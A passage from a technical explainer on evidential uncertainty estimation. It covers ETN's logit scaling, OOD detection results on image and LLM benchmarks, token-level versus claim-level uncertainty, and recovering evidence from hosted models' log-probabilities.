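2. ETN draws 20 values of a and computes Dirichlet parameters α_k = softplus(a z_k) + b for each, where b is a trainable constant.
3. It averages the expected class probabilities over the 20 draws.

For logits of (3, 1, 0) and b = 1, raising a from 1 to 10 lowers u = K/S from 0.37 to 0.07. A single positive factor does not change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Chun and colleagues chose softplus because exponentials of large logits made the total evidence overflow.

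Training uses a small set of labeled, familiar examples, such as 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images or 20% of the ImageNet validation images. The target for each example is a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 10,000 for the correct class and 1 for every other class. One term of the loss measures how far the predicted distribution is from this target, and a second keeps the distribution of a close to a chosen prior. The loss has no term for unfamiliar inputs, as in other evidential training without outliers.

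The image experiments used a VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The language experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions in reading comprehension (RACE) or elementary science (OBQA). These experiments used only the logits for the answers A, B, C and D, so K was 4. The OOD questions came from technical subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The table gives the AUPR with familiar inputs as positives. Mutual information, computed from the Dirichlet distribution, is one of ETN's measures of epistemic uncertainty.

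| Familiar data and OOD data | Fine-tuned model, largest probability | ETN, largest probability | ETN, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.733 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.791 | 0.867 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet, sketches | 0.642 | 0.749 | 0.680 |
| ImageNet, artistic renditions | 0.731 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| RACE, MMLU | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0.945 |
| OBQA, MMLU | 0.898 | 0.917 | 0.898 |

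The fine-tuned model is a weak baseline for images. Chun and colleagues retrained all its weights on the small adaptation set, and its ImageNet accuracy was then only 46.0%, compared with 79.6% for ETN. The network before fine-tuning, scored by softmax confidence or energy, would be a fairer baseline, but they did not include it. On RACE, fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly, and ETN's improvement in OOD detection was also small.

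The largest probability also detected OOD inputs at least about as well as mutual information in every row, so the explicit measure of epistemic uncertainty brought no clear benefit. The closest substitute for raw logits in the experiments is static scaling, which uses the same a for every input. On ImageNet, its mutual information was 21.5% worse than ETN's at detecting OOD inputs, and its total evidence was about 17% worse at identifying correct predictions, though its largest probability was slightly better than ETN's at the latter task. An input-dependent factor thus mainly makes the total evidence more informative. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that the case for ETN is largely empirical and that the success of such simple scaling may reflect limits of evidential training itself.

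### Uncertainty about a token and about a claim

These scores suit four-way multiple choice because the whole answer is a single token. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) classifies LogTokU as a token-level score, suited to single-token tasks or to longer outputs scored by their last token.

In ordinary text, uncertainty about the next token can differ from uncertainty about a claim. A model asked for the capital of Australia might begin with "Canberra", "The" or "It", and all three can lead to the same correct answer, so the first token is uncertain although the claim is not. Conversely, once a model has written "Barack", it may assign "Obama" a probability close to 1 even if the question was about a different president.

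LogTokU partly addresses this by treating ties between strong tokens as harmless and scoring a response by its weakest tokens. Other methods give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. TokenSAR judges each token's relevance using a model that predicts whether one sentence implies another, and CoT-UQ asks the language model to pick out keywords. Even with these methods, large logits are not evidence that a response is true, because a widely repeated misconception can produce them for the same reason a widely repeated fact can.

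### Access to the logits

Many hosted language models return log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, or none. Log-probabilities don't preserve the overall level of the logits, so a user can't recover the total evidence from them. They are also never positive, so EU is 1 for every token if a user mistakes them for logits and sets negative evidence to zero. A user can still compute the margin between the top two tokens from their log-probabilities.

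Even a full list would not be enough to recover the logits, because developers usually train language models with variants of Adam, which does not keep the average logit at zero. ETN needs more access, because its small network takes the last hidden features as input.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains an accessible proxy model to reproduce the hosted model's responses. It then runs each prompt and response through the proxy and treats the proxy's largest logits as Dirichlet evidence, much as LogTokU does. Because the evidence total comes from the proxy's logits, it can miss gaps in the hosted model's knowledge that the proxy does not share.
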